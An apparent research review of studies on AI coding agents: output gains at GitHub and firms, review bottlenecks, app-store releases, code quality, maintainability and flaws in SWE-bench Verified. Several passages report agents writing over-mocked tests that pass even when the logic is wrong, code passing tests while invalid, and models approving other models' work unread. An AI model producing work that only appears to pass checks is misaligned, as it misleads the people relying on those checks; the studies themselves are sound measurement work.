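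He and colleagues ran four checks. First, developers trying to please the chief technology officer should have changed their habits soon after the email, whether or not they used AI. Output changed little then, and each developer's output rose when they adopted AI. Second, splitting work into more pull requests should have made each one smaller, but the median grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Third, the extra work was not mainly routine. Features per developer roughly doubled and bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, while maintenance grew at about the same rate as pull requests overall. Fourth, longer hours explain at most a fifth of the total gain. The average developer was active on about one more day a month, and activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

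The evidence against developers splitting their work into more pull requests is weaker than it looks. An increase in changed lines may only mean that AI writes longer code for the same job. When He and colleagues compare developers within the same month, pull requests rise by about 15% at adoption but changed lines by only 6%, which could be due to chance. The classification of pull requests by type relies mainly on titles, which AI tools write in a more regular format than people do, and a third of the pull requests fitted no category. The checks make deliberate gaming unlikely, but they don't show that the extra code was worth having.

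The review of pull requests before merging changed more clearly. The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A pull request merged in April 2026 had therefore received less human scrutiny, on average, than one merged in early 2025, which makes merging a weaker sign of quality than it used to be. Easier approval does not explain the rise in output, because the number of pull requests that developers opened grew slightly more than the number merged.

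Merge counts can be even weaker evidence on public GitHub projects. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined a sample of 2,019 pull requests made with Claude Code. The pull request's author had merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. For projects like these, merge counts mostly reflect how often developers decided that they had finished.

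At the company with the target, reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The number of reverts per developer grew by about 1.4 times, but total output grew faster. After the researchers adjusted for how busy developers were, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If thinner review had let through many obvious faults, both measures should have risen. Neither would detect a fault that nobody had noticed yet, an outage that engineers fixed without reverting anything, or code that works today but will be hard to change in two years.

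The company's spending on AI also grew faster than its output. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Claude Code spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, not counting the cost of Cursor or of reviewers' time.

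## From code written to software shipped

After a pull request is merged, somebody still has to decide when the next version is ready, test it as a whole and release it, and users then have to find it and want it. Two large studies follow work into these later stages, one among developers on GitHub and the other inside several hundred firms. In both, agents increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software.

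### Commits up 180%, releases up 30%

Demirer and colleagues combined the public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal data on who used Copilot. They inferred when developers started using other agents from public traces, such as a developer's first commit to a CLAUDE.md file. They took the comparison developers from one year earlier. Because people tend to install new tools when they are busy, each comparison developer had to have opened a pull request on the matching date.

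The same comparison for two products without AI shows how much of this bias remains. Commits jumped when developers subscribed to GitHub Pro (a paid account) or first used Docker (a tool for packaging software), but most of the jump faded within about five weeks. After 21 to 30 weeks, the estimated increase in commits was 14% for GitHub Pro and 23% for Docker, compared with 109% for interactive agents. Demirer and colleagues treat the 14% as no lasting effect. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so 23% may overstate the bias.

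The table gives the estimated change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Projects" are the separate codebases a developer commits to in a week.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
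| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

The study's headline figures of roughly 40%, 140% and 180% are running totals of the commits row, adding one generation at a time. The same addition gives a total gain of about 50% for projects and 30% for releases. The autocomplete estimates come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the 180% adds together gains from different groups of developers. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that a later version of the study covers over 500,000 developers and puts the gains at 240% for commits, 80% for projects and still 30% for releases.

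Comparing 180% more commits with 30% more releases slightly exaggerates the loss, because only the commit figure includes autonomous agents. These agents do not issue releases themselves, so the releases row has no estimate for them. The gap is still wide when only autocomplete and interactive agents are counted, with developers making about 145% more commits and 30% more releases.

The percentages are also averages that count every developer equally, however much code they write. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Less active developers gained most, with interactive agents raising commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. The total amount of code therefore probably grew by much less than the headline figure.

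Releases are a coarse unit too. For each week, Demirer and colleagues counted how many of the projects a developer had worked on in the past twelve weeks issued at least one release. If the online shop releases a new version every second Friday, its count is the same whether each version contains 20 changes or 40. Some of the drop between commits and releases may therefore be due to fixed release schedules. On the other hand, a developer who uses an agent to make one small fix in each of three busy projects gets credit for the releases of all three. The calculation also leaves out developers who had issued no releases before adoption, which is most of them.

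The average also combines tools with different results. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. The Copilot estimate is very imprecise, and people who chose Claude Code early may have been more skilled, so these figures can't reliably rank the products.

Better models seem to have mattered more than practice. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, the gain in commits shrank and then levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, before rising sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. If practice alone had driven the gain, it should have grown more steadily. This evidence is useful because He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations at the company with the doubling target, but it comes from one tool and one jump.

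### Why more code can add so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of production that has the same six stages as the table. At each stage, someone has to combine their own work with the output of the previous stage. Lines of code become a commit only after a developer has checked that they belong together, and a pull request becomes part of a project only after someone has reviewed it. An agent that speeds up the first stage does not reduce the work needed at later stages, and may increase it.

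How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next. If human work became 1% more expensive relative to code, a firm free to adjust would therefore use only about 0.25% more code per unit of human work.

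A simplified case, offered purely as an illustration, shows what such a low elasticity does. Let A be the amount of code, H the amount of human work on it, and Y the finished software, with equal weight on the two inputs:

Y = (0.5 × A^−3 + 0.5 × H^−3)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. At the start A, H and Y are all 1. If an agent doubles the code and the human work stays the same,

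Y = (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21,

so twice the code gives 21% more software. With ten times the code, the first term shrinks to 0.0005 and the gain is 26%. With unlimited code it vanishes, and Y is 0.5^(−1/3), which is still 1.26 after rounding. From then on only more human work can raise output.

The ceiling depends strongly on the elasticity, and also on the weights. With the same equal weights, unlimited code could double the output at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiply it by eight at 0.75. In the full model, Demirer and colleagues put a weight of about 0.75 on the previous stage's output. This raises the ceiling at a single stage from 26% to 59%, but the gain then has to pass through several stages.

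They chose the weight and the elasticity to fit the autocomplete figures, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. If a gain multiplies one stage's output by G, the model multiplies the next stage's output by

(0.75 × G^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Starting from 3.28 times as many lines and applying the formula five times gives the predictions below.

| Stage | Observed with autocomplete | Predicted |
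|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% |

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of lines would increase releases by just over 9%, so autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the gain possible from faster typing. The additional 20% from interactive agents must therefore come from help at later stages, such as combining changes across files or summarising them for a reviewer. When Demirer and colleagues treated interactive agents as if they only wrote lines, the model predicted far too small a gain at the stages between writing code and releasing it. It also greatly underestimated the gain in pull requests from autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves. A modest improvement at a stage close to release can therefore increase releases more than a huge increase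 in the number of lines written.

Fitting two adjustable numbers to five data points does not give strong evidence for a particular elasticity, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. They assume that both numbers are the same at every stage, although reviewing a pull request is very different from bundling lines into a file. They also hold human work at the later stages fixed. The elasticity of 0.25 therefore describes software development as people organised it when they adopted these tools, and it could rise if they reorganise. The general conclusion that human work limits the gain depends much less on the exact value.

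### More apps but no larger audience

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps fell for years, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, but that increase began before agents became common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

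The new apps did not attract more use in total. For each month's new apps, the researchers added up downloads in the first three months, using the number of ratings instead for Apple's store, where they could not see downloads. The totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google and fell for Chrome, where they had been falling before agents arrived. These figures cover only recently launched apps, so they do not show whether people used more software overall or whether established apps improved.

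A growing share of the new apps had almost no audience. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that this rules out a benefit from people finding apps better suited to them.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose new apps in Apple's App Store double from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share reaching ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%. The number reaching ten ratings would still rise, from 8,400 to 11,200. A timetable app for one school may also be worth a lot to its few users, even if none of them rate it. But the figures are evidence against a wave of popular new products, or of small products that together draw many more users.

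They do not explain why the audience stayed the same size. The extra apps may be poor, because an agent makes it easy to publish something that nobody has tested or improved. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but compete for users' limited attention, in which case even a perfect coding agent would not increase total use.

### What changed inside firms

App stores contain very little of the software that companies write for their own use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, a service that companies use to track their engineering teams' work. The August version draws on about 300 million events, including code changes, meetings and tasks in Jira, a common system for assigning and tracking work.

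The study uses difference-in-differences, comparing firms that adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Before introducing a tool, a firm usually has to get security and legal approval and run a pilot. Chen and Stratton argue that the length of this process has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. This is reasonable, though a firm expecting a busy year might speed up approval.

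Agents raised firms' lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants had smaller effects of 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. The agent figures are far below the 741% for lines on GitHub, but they measure output across whole firms, and a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers never open the tool. For example, if a third of a firm's engineers use an agent and write 90% more code, the firm as a whole writes 30% more.

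Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues, which close once the code is running in the live product, and "epics", which are whole features or projects. Neither rose significantly after firms adopted agents. Finished work may well have grown, but the estimates rule out a gain larger than 12% of the usual level, so it grew by less than half as much as lines of code.

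Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average predicted time. This makes it less likely that teams with agents are doing more work by taking on bigger issues rather than more of them, provided that the predictions pick up whatever makes the new issues harder.

Firms could also have benefited by producing the same software with fewer people. Using LinkedIn profiles, Chen and Stratton found no measurable change in total employment and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9%. For engineers alone, they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so sizeable cuts remain possible.

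The result for finished work has since changed. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a version from 14 November that adds data up to August 2026 and covers 655 firms. Lines of code now rise by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%. The last figure is of borderline significance, but it is above the ceiling in the August version. It is unclear what caused the change, because the extra months include newer agents and give firms more time to adapt, and the set of firms is also different. The headline that agents produce "more code but no more software" is therefore out of date, or at least doubtful, for these firms. A weaker version of the claim still holds, since resolved issues grew by only about 38% as much as pull requests (13.7 ÷ 35.7).

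### How review becomes the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes the August figures from Ars Technica. After firms adopted agents, the time between submitting and merging a pull request rose by 49% on average. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. There were also 23% more pull requests, so the total number of comments rose by about 66% (1.23 × 1.35 ≈ 1.66).

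Review can slow down much more than the number of changes would suggest, because queues grow quickly when the reviewer has little time to spare. Suppose only one person at the online shop may approve changes to the payment code, and this person can do ten reviews a day. Eight new changes arrive daily, and one in eight comes back for a second look, making nine reviews. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from arrival to the end of a review is

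1 ÷ (10 − 9) = 1 day.

If two of the eight changes need a second review instead of one, the reviewer has ten reviews to do each day and no spare time. The queue then keeps growing, even though the developers are submitting no more changes than before. If they also submit more, it grows faster. Real firms prevent this by finding more reviewers or reviewing less carefully.

The firms in Chen and Stratton's data mostly seem to have spent more time reviewing code. In the August version, the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%. Woodruff reports that in the November version, time spent coding fell by an estimated 22.7% and time spent reviewing rose by 43.4%. The company with the doubling target instead let human review become less thorough.

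A firm cannot double its review capacity as quickly as it can double its subscription to a coding agent, because reviewers rely on knowledge of the code that takes months to build up. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew that part of the code. A new employee at the shop could read the change to the payment code on the first day, but wouldn't know that one bank rejects refunds in a certain format.

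The reason reviewers send back more changes is less certain. In Chen and Stratton's model, agents can lower the quality of the code that reaches reviewers, which would explain the extra comments and revisions. But firms may also have become stricter. One engineer they interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated commits and a new rule that a senior colleague must approve all such code. A rule like that would lengthen reviews even for good changes. Better agents would fix the quality problem, but the stricter reviews would remain until managers trusted the agents enough to change the rule.

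Companies that build or test software report similar pressure. An O'Reilly article describes 28 million test runs from CircleCI, a company that automatically tests code changes. Activity on separate branches was very high, but the flow of changes into main codebases was flat or falling. The article also cites a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, who said that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down any more, but that checking that the code works, reviewing it and keeping it secure do. Her account carries some weight because Anthropic has an incentive to present its own use of agents as smooth.

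Not everyone has this bottleneck. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) distinguishes the problem facing a solo developer with no users from the one facing a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can merge whatever appears to work. This may partly explain why new apps have multiplied while established firms have gained less.

### Whether the gap will last

These studies may miss some of the benefit. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out software that companies build for themselves. If an accountant at the online shop uses an agent to write a script that matches payments to invoices, the script never appears as a release or an app. *The Customer Is the Builder (2026)* is about customers who make their own software, but for one of its main examples it does not measure whether the new tool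 replaced a purchase.

This is a good reason not to treat the app stores as a measure of everything agents have produced. It is a weaker objection to Chen and Stratton, because Jira issues include work on internal systems. Issue counts would still leave out the accountant's script if nobody opened an issue for it, and they would not reflect an improvement in quality that left the number of issues unchanged. Defects could shift the answer in either direction, since a count overstates the value of code that needs repair later.

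Another reply is that firms need time to reorganise. Demirer, Horton and colleagues argue in a separate paper that the larger effects of AI will probably come from redesigning jobs and production, not from speeding up existing tasks. The simplified formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer spends half the week coding and half on everything else. An agent then takes over the coding and produces ten times as much, and the developer spends the whole week on the other half of the job. Now A is 10 and H is 2:

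Y = (0.5 × 10^−3 + 0.5 × 2^−3)^(−1/3) = 0.063^(−1/3) ≈ 2.5.

Without the change in working time, the same agent would have raised output by only 26%. The example is too simple, because nobody can hand over all coding without spending time on instructions, and some people who code well are poor at reviewing or planning. Still, the firms Chen and Stratton studied have moved in this direction by shifting time from coding to review, and the higher November estimate for resolved issues is what one would expect if this reply is right. But better agents alone would also raise the estimate, so it doesn't show how much reorganisation has helped.

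The most far-reaching reply is that AI will also review the code. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers behind the GitHub study expect AI to relieve bottlenecks as it improves. In their model, an agent could do this by taking over work at a later stage or by writing code that needs less checking. If better code cuts review time from 30 minutes per change to 15, a reviewer can handle twice as many changes in the same time.

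Most firms now use AI to review code, but it still does a small part of the reviewing. Slashdot reports that by March 2026, about 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August data used some kind of AI review, but AI wrote only 23.3% of review comments and took part in 10.8% of pull requests. A more recent survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders suggests wider use. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code those same agents wrote. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck for 45%, and only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

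Chen and Stratton simulated how faster review would affect software output. If review continues at its current pace, output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, according to Woodruff. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. A five-year projection from a stylised model is too unreliable for planning a budget, but the ratio between the two figures shows why firms will be eager to automate review.

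An agent can run tests and look for known kinds of mistakes, but other checks will be harder to automate. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist supervising a coding agent who found that a calculation was physically invalid even though it had passed the numerical tests. A second agent with the same tests might have approved it. Better models could catch more of these errors, particularly if someone writes down the knowledge they need.

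Firms may also measure the wrong thing. Woodruff points out that approval times fall both when people get better tools for understanding a change and when a firm lets a model approve another model's work without anyone reading it. The two look the same on a dashboard, and the difference may take months to appear in the software.

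## The quality of agent-written code

An agent that finishes a feature in an hour saves less time than it seems to if developers spend the next few months repairing the result. Programmers call the extra work that a quick change leaves for later "technical debt". Researchers look for it by scanning whole projects with automatic checkers, recording which changes maintainers accept, tracking who later changes merged lines, and asking people or agents new to the code to build on it.

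### Warnings and complexity after adoption

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated adoption from the first commit of a Cursor instruction file. It used difference-in-differences to compare these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file, used the same programming languages, and had been similarly active beforehand.

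To measure quality, they ran SonarQube, a program that scans code without running it. It counts warnings, each marking a passage that breaks a rule about reliability, security or ease of maintenance, though some are false alarms. It also calculates cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. A function that checks the country, then the currency inside that check, then the month inside that one, scores higher than a function that makes three separate checks in a row.

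In the first month after adoption, projects made 55% more commits than expected and added three to five times as many lines. By the third month, both gains had disappeared, but warnings and complexity stayed high. Agarwal and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, then applied the method to agents that open pull requests. They separated projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from those that had already used an AI editor such as Cursor. The table shows average changes after adoption, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

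| Measure | Cursor (806 projects) | Agent as first AI tool (401 projects) | Agent after an AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (n.s.) | +36% | +3% (n.s.) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (n.s.) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (n.s.) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated lines | +7% (n.s.) | +8% (n.s.) | −1% (n.s.) |

Complexity rose in all three groups, whether or not output did. The results in the last column are the least reliable because those projects were already more complex than their comparison group two months before adopting an agent, and that group had only 73 projects.

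The number of warnings also rises when a project gets bigger. If the online shop's 20,000 lines produce 400 warnings and an agent adds 6,000 lines of the same quality, the count rises by 30% to 520, even though the code is no worse than before. He, Miller and colleagues think this explains much of their result. In a second model, which includes each project's size in each month, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. The larger codebase is still more work to maintain, but the extra work may be worthwhile if the new code does something useful.

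The second model also gives a way to check whether the debt explains why the speed gain disappeared. In that model, the number of lines a project adds in the following month is proportional to its complexity raised to the power −0.718. A 42% rise in complexity therefore multiplies it by

1.42^(−0.718) ≈ 0.78,

a loss of 22%. Cursor itself multiplies lines added by about 2.8, so complexity would have to rise more than fourfold to cancel the gain. He, Miller and colleagues think it more likely that many developers got frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Output was still higher in months when somebody edited the Cursor instruction file, which fits this explanation, though a month with such an edit is bound to be one in which people were working on the project. If they are right, the brief gain says more about the tools of 2024 and early 2025 than about debt.

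Complexity also rose more in projects that had no written instructions for their agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) went back to the projects where an agent was the first AI tool and checked which had committed instructions for it, such as coding standards. Complexity rose by 53% in projects without instructions and by 27% in those with them, and warnings rose 1.7 times as much without them. Both groups gained speed. An instruction to reuse a project's existing date functions, for example, might keep the agent from writing a second, slightly different set. But teams that write instructions probably also review code more carefully, and the paper presents the link only as a hypothesis to test. Writing the instructions takes so little effort that it is reasonable to do so before the hypothesis is tested.

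### Which changes maintainers accept

Much of the research on how often maintainers accept agents' pull requests uses *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents had made on GitHub by August 2025. Acceptance rates differ widely between agents. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), maintainers accepted 83% of pull requests from Codex and 45% of those from Copilot. They accepted documentation changes more often than features or bug fixes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers rejected 46% of 3,225 bug fixes from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

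Human-written pull requests are usually accepted more often than agent-written ones. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports acceptance rates of 84% for Claude Code and 91% for people, with similar amounts of revision.

Agents' pull requests are often rejected for reasons that have little to do with the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests from popular projects. They found a visible failure by the agent, such as a failing test, in 36%. Another 31% were duplicates, trial runs, abandoned changes or similar cases, and 33% had no visible reason for rejection. Acceptance is also an ambiguous sign of quality, since 79% of 364 merged pull requests showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for or made any change.

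How an agent submits its work also affects its score. Copilot opens a draft pull request while it is still working, so a failed attempt can count as a rejection. With Codex, a developer can look at the result first and open a pull request only if it seems worthwhile. The gap between 83% and 45% is therefore poor evidence about which agent writes better code.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to make software run faster, shows where the gap between agents and people arises. It compared pull requests from both in the same projects. Someone other than the author approved 53% of the human pull requests and 35% of the agents'. After approval, projects merged almost all of them, 96% and 95%. Without approval, projects still merged 61% of the human ones, usually because the author did it, but only 12% of the agents'. The overall acceptance rates are therefore

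people: 0.53 × 96% + 0.47 × 61% ≈ 80%

agents: 0.35 × 95% + 0.65 × 12% ≈ 41%.

If unapproved human changes had been merged at the same 12% rate as unapproved agent changes, the overall merge rate for humans would have been 57%, and the gap between humans and agents would have shrunk from about 39 points to 16. So more than half of the gap comes from people merging their own work without approval. The rest could be because agents write worse code or propose less useful changes, or because reviewers distrust them.

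### What happens to code after the merge

Churn is the share of code that somebody changes or deletes soon after it was written. High churn has traditionally been associated with defects, and *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026) found higher churn in agents' contributions than in human code. But high churn doesn't necessarily mean the code was bad. Agents also make throwaway prototypes easy to build, as Robbes and colleagues point out, and developers rewrite good code when they extend a successful feature.

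In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed the lines added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026 and classified the purpose of every commit that later altered them. Developers changed agents' lines about as often as human lines overall, but corrected them 46% more often. Agents' code also needed more maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review, with about 6% more for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed changes.

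The finding of extra corrections is less certain than the finding of a similar overall rate. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports 88 analyses of the same 854,139 lines, varying choices that earlier researchers had made differently, including how to decide whether a change was a correction. Simple keyword rules for commit messages agreed poorly with human judgement, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while language models scored about 0.7. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result for corrections depended on the method used to identify them. Xia and Miller's finding may well hold for the projects they studied, because they used rules backed up by a language model, and their labels matched one researcher's almost perfectly on 100 commits.

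Another choice was whether to treat each line as independent evidence. Suppose the online shop changes its payment provider and a developer rewrites 5,000 agent-written lines in one commit. An analysis that treats lines as independent counts that one decision as 5,000 signs of trouble, even though it had nothing to do with the quality of the code. When every line counted as independent, 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects found that people changed lines written by the autonomous agent Devin sooner than human-written ones. When the analyses allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, no more than chance would produce. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code under almost every choice of method.

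Reverts stayed flat at the company with the doubling target that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied. But reverts are a narrower measure, because they don't include faulty changes that a team fixes with another commit.

### Building on code that AI wrote

A more direct test of maintainability is to give the code to somebody new. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) had 76 developers add a feature to a small recipe website, about half of them with AI assistants. They then randomly assigned the resulting code to 75 other developers, who extended the feature without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for developers who received AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the rest. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code, so the experiment found no slowdown but could have missed a moderate one. The quality of the extended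 code did not differ significantly either.

Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence than the Cursor study, although the developers who used AI in the first phase were those who preferred to. The experiment took place in late 2024, mostly with Copilot and ChatGPT, so a person had usually guided the AI in small steps. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase finished it.

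Borg and colleagues' result and the Cursor study's result can both be right. Borg and colleagues timed one change to a small program, while the Cursor study used SonarQube to add up the warnings and complexity of whole projects as they grew. If the online shop grew, the team would have more parts to maintain, even if each part were as easy to change as before.

Experiments with current kinds of agents have so far used agents as the maintainers. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sequences of three real changes from Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once on top of the human developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on top of their own changes, and the gap was 14 points when the tests for all earlier tasks also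 had to pass.

The agents' code was wrong more often, and these earlier mistakes caused nearly all of the damage. In two-thirds of cases, the agents were building on their own code that had already failed a test for an earlier task. Correct code from an agent was no harder for an agent to extend. When the code passed all the earlier tests and the next task was not already solved, the agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

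Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agent-written code could be harder for agents to work on than human code, even when it passed its tests. They deleted functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. Agents then had to solve a follow-up issue on both the rewritten and the original human code. In most comparisons they did worse on the rewritten code, by up to 13.1 points. Standard complexity scores generally did not explain the difference, but small changes in how the code checked inputs and handled errors did. For example, the shop's original date function might reject an empty date, while the agent's version fills in today's. Both versions could pass the existing tests and get the same SonarQube score, but a new feature that relies on the rejection would fail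 with the agent's version.

The two experiments may have produced different results because the agents built on different kinds of code. Pan and colleagues used mostly small projects and small changes, while the penalty in the other study was largest for one model on long edits across several files. The human code may also have had an advantage in that study, because the project's developers had written the follow-up solution and its tests for that code. Neither experiment shows how a human maintainer would have fared.

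### Tests and reviews

If the main problem is mistakes that the tests miss, the quality of the tests matters a great deal. Agents often write tests with mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of a program. A test of the shop's refund page should use a mock for the bank so that it doesn't move real money. But if the test also mocks the function that calculates the refund, it will pass even when the calculation is wrong.

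*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* examined 1.2 million commits from 2025. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other commits. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. These figures imply that about 15% of all agent commits changed tests without adding a mock (0.23 × 0.64), compared with about 10% of other commits (0.13 × 0.74). Agents therefore changed tests more often both with and without adding mocks, though their commits are also larger and so have more room for test changes. The study identified mocks by looking for names containing words such as "mock" or "fake", so it measured how common mocks are but not how many replace something the test should have checked.

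Developers who work with agents also seem to test slightly more. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agent activity began, along with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. All three measures of testing improved slightly, pull request descriptions became 77% longer, and coding effort stayed about the same. The longer descriptions are weak evidence of better documentation, because agents readily produce long summaries and a longer summary is not necessarily more useful.

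Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but this also happened in the comparison projects, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend in software development rather than to agent adoption. AI may still be part of that trend, since developers in projects without visible agents can use chatbots, or agents that leave no trace. However, reviews took longer in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, so laxer review is not universal.

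## Coding benchmarks and what their scores predict

Acceptance rates on GitHub are a poor way to rank agents, because people give each agent different work. Benchmarks avoid this problem, and AI labs quote benchmark scores when they release a model. The scores are useful only if the tasks are fair and the grading rewards what developers want. The best-known coding benchmarks have had problems with both their tasks and their grading.

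### How a SWE-bench task works

Each task in SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, is based on a GitHub issue and the pull request that resolved it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to that code. It doesn't get the human solution, called the gold patch, or the tests used to grade its patch.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. A program applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes after the human fix. The second passes both before and after that fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves. If the online shop's invoice bug were a task, the first set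 would check that an invoice dated 31 January falls due at the end of February, and the second would include the tests for the gift-voucher page.

The original SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 850 from the web framework Django and 386 from the mathematics library SymPy, so more than half came from two projects. Many tasks had vague descriptions or unreasonable tests. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three independent reviews per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of coding ability.

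### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

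In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task came from a pull request that added a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the tests import the function by name, so a correct patch fails if it uses a different one. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for behavior the issue didn't describe. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three separate bugs in SymPy. The task described only one of them, but its tests covered all three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

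These percentages apply to the tasks o3 found difficult, not to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number about 82, and

82 ÷ 500 ≈ 16%.

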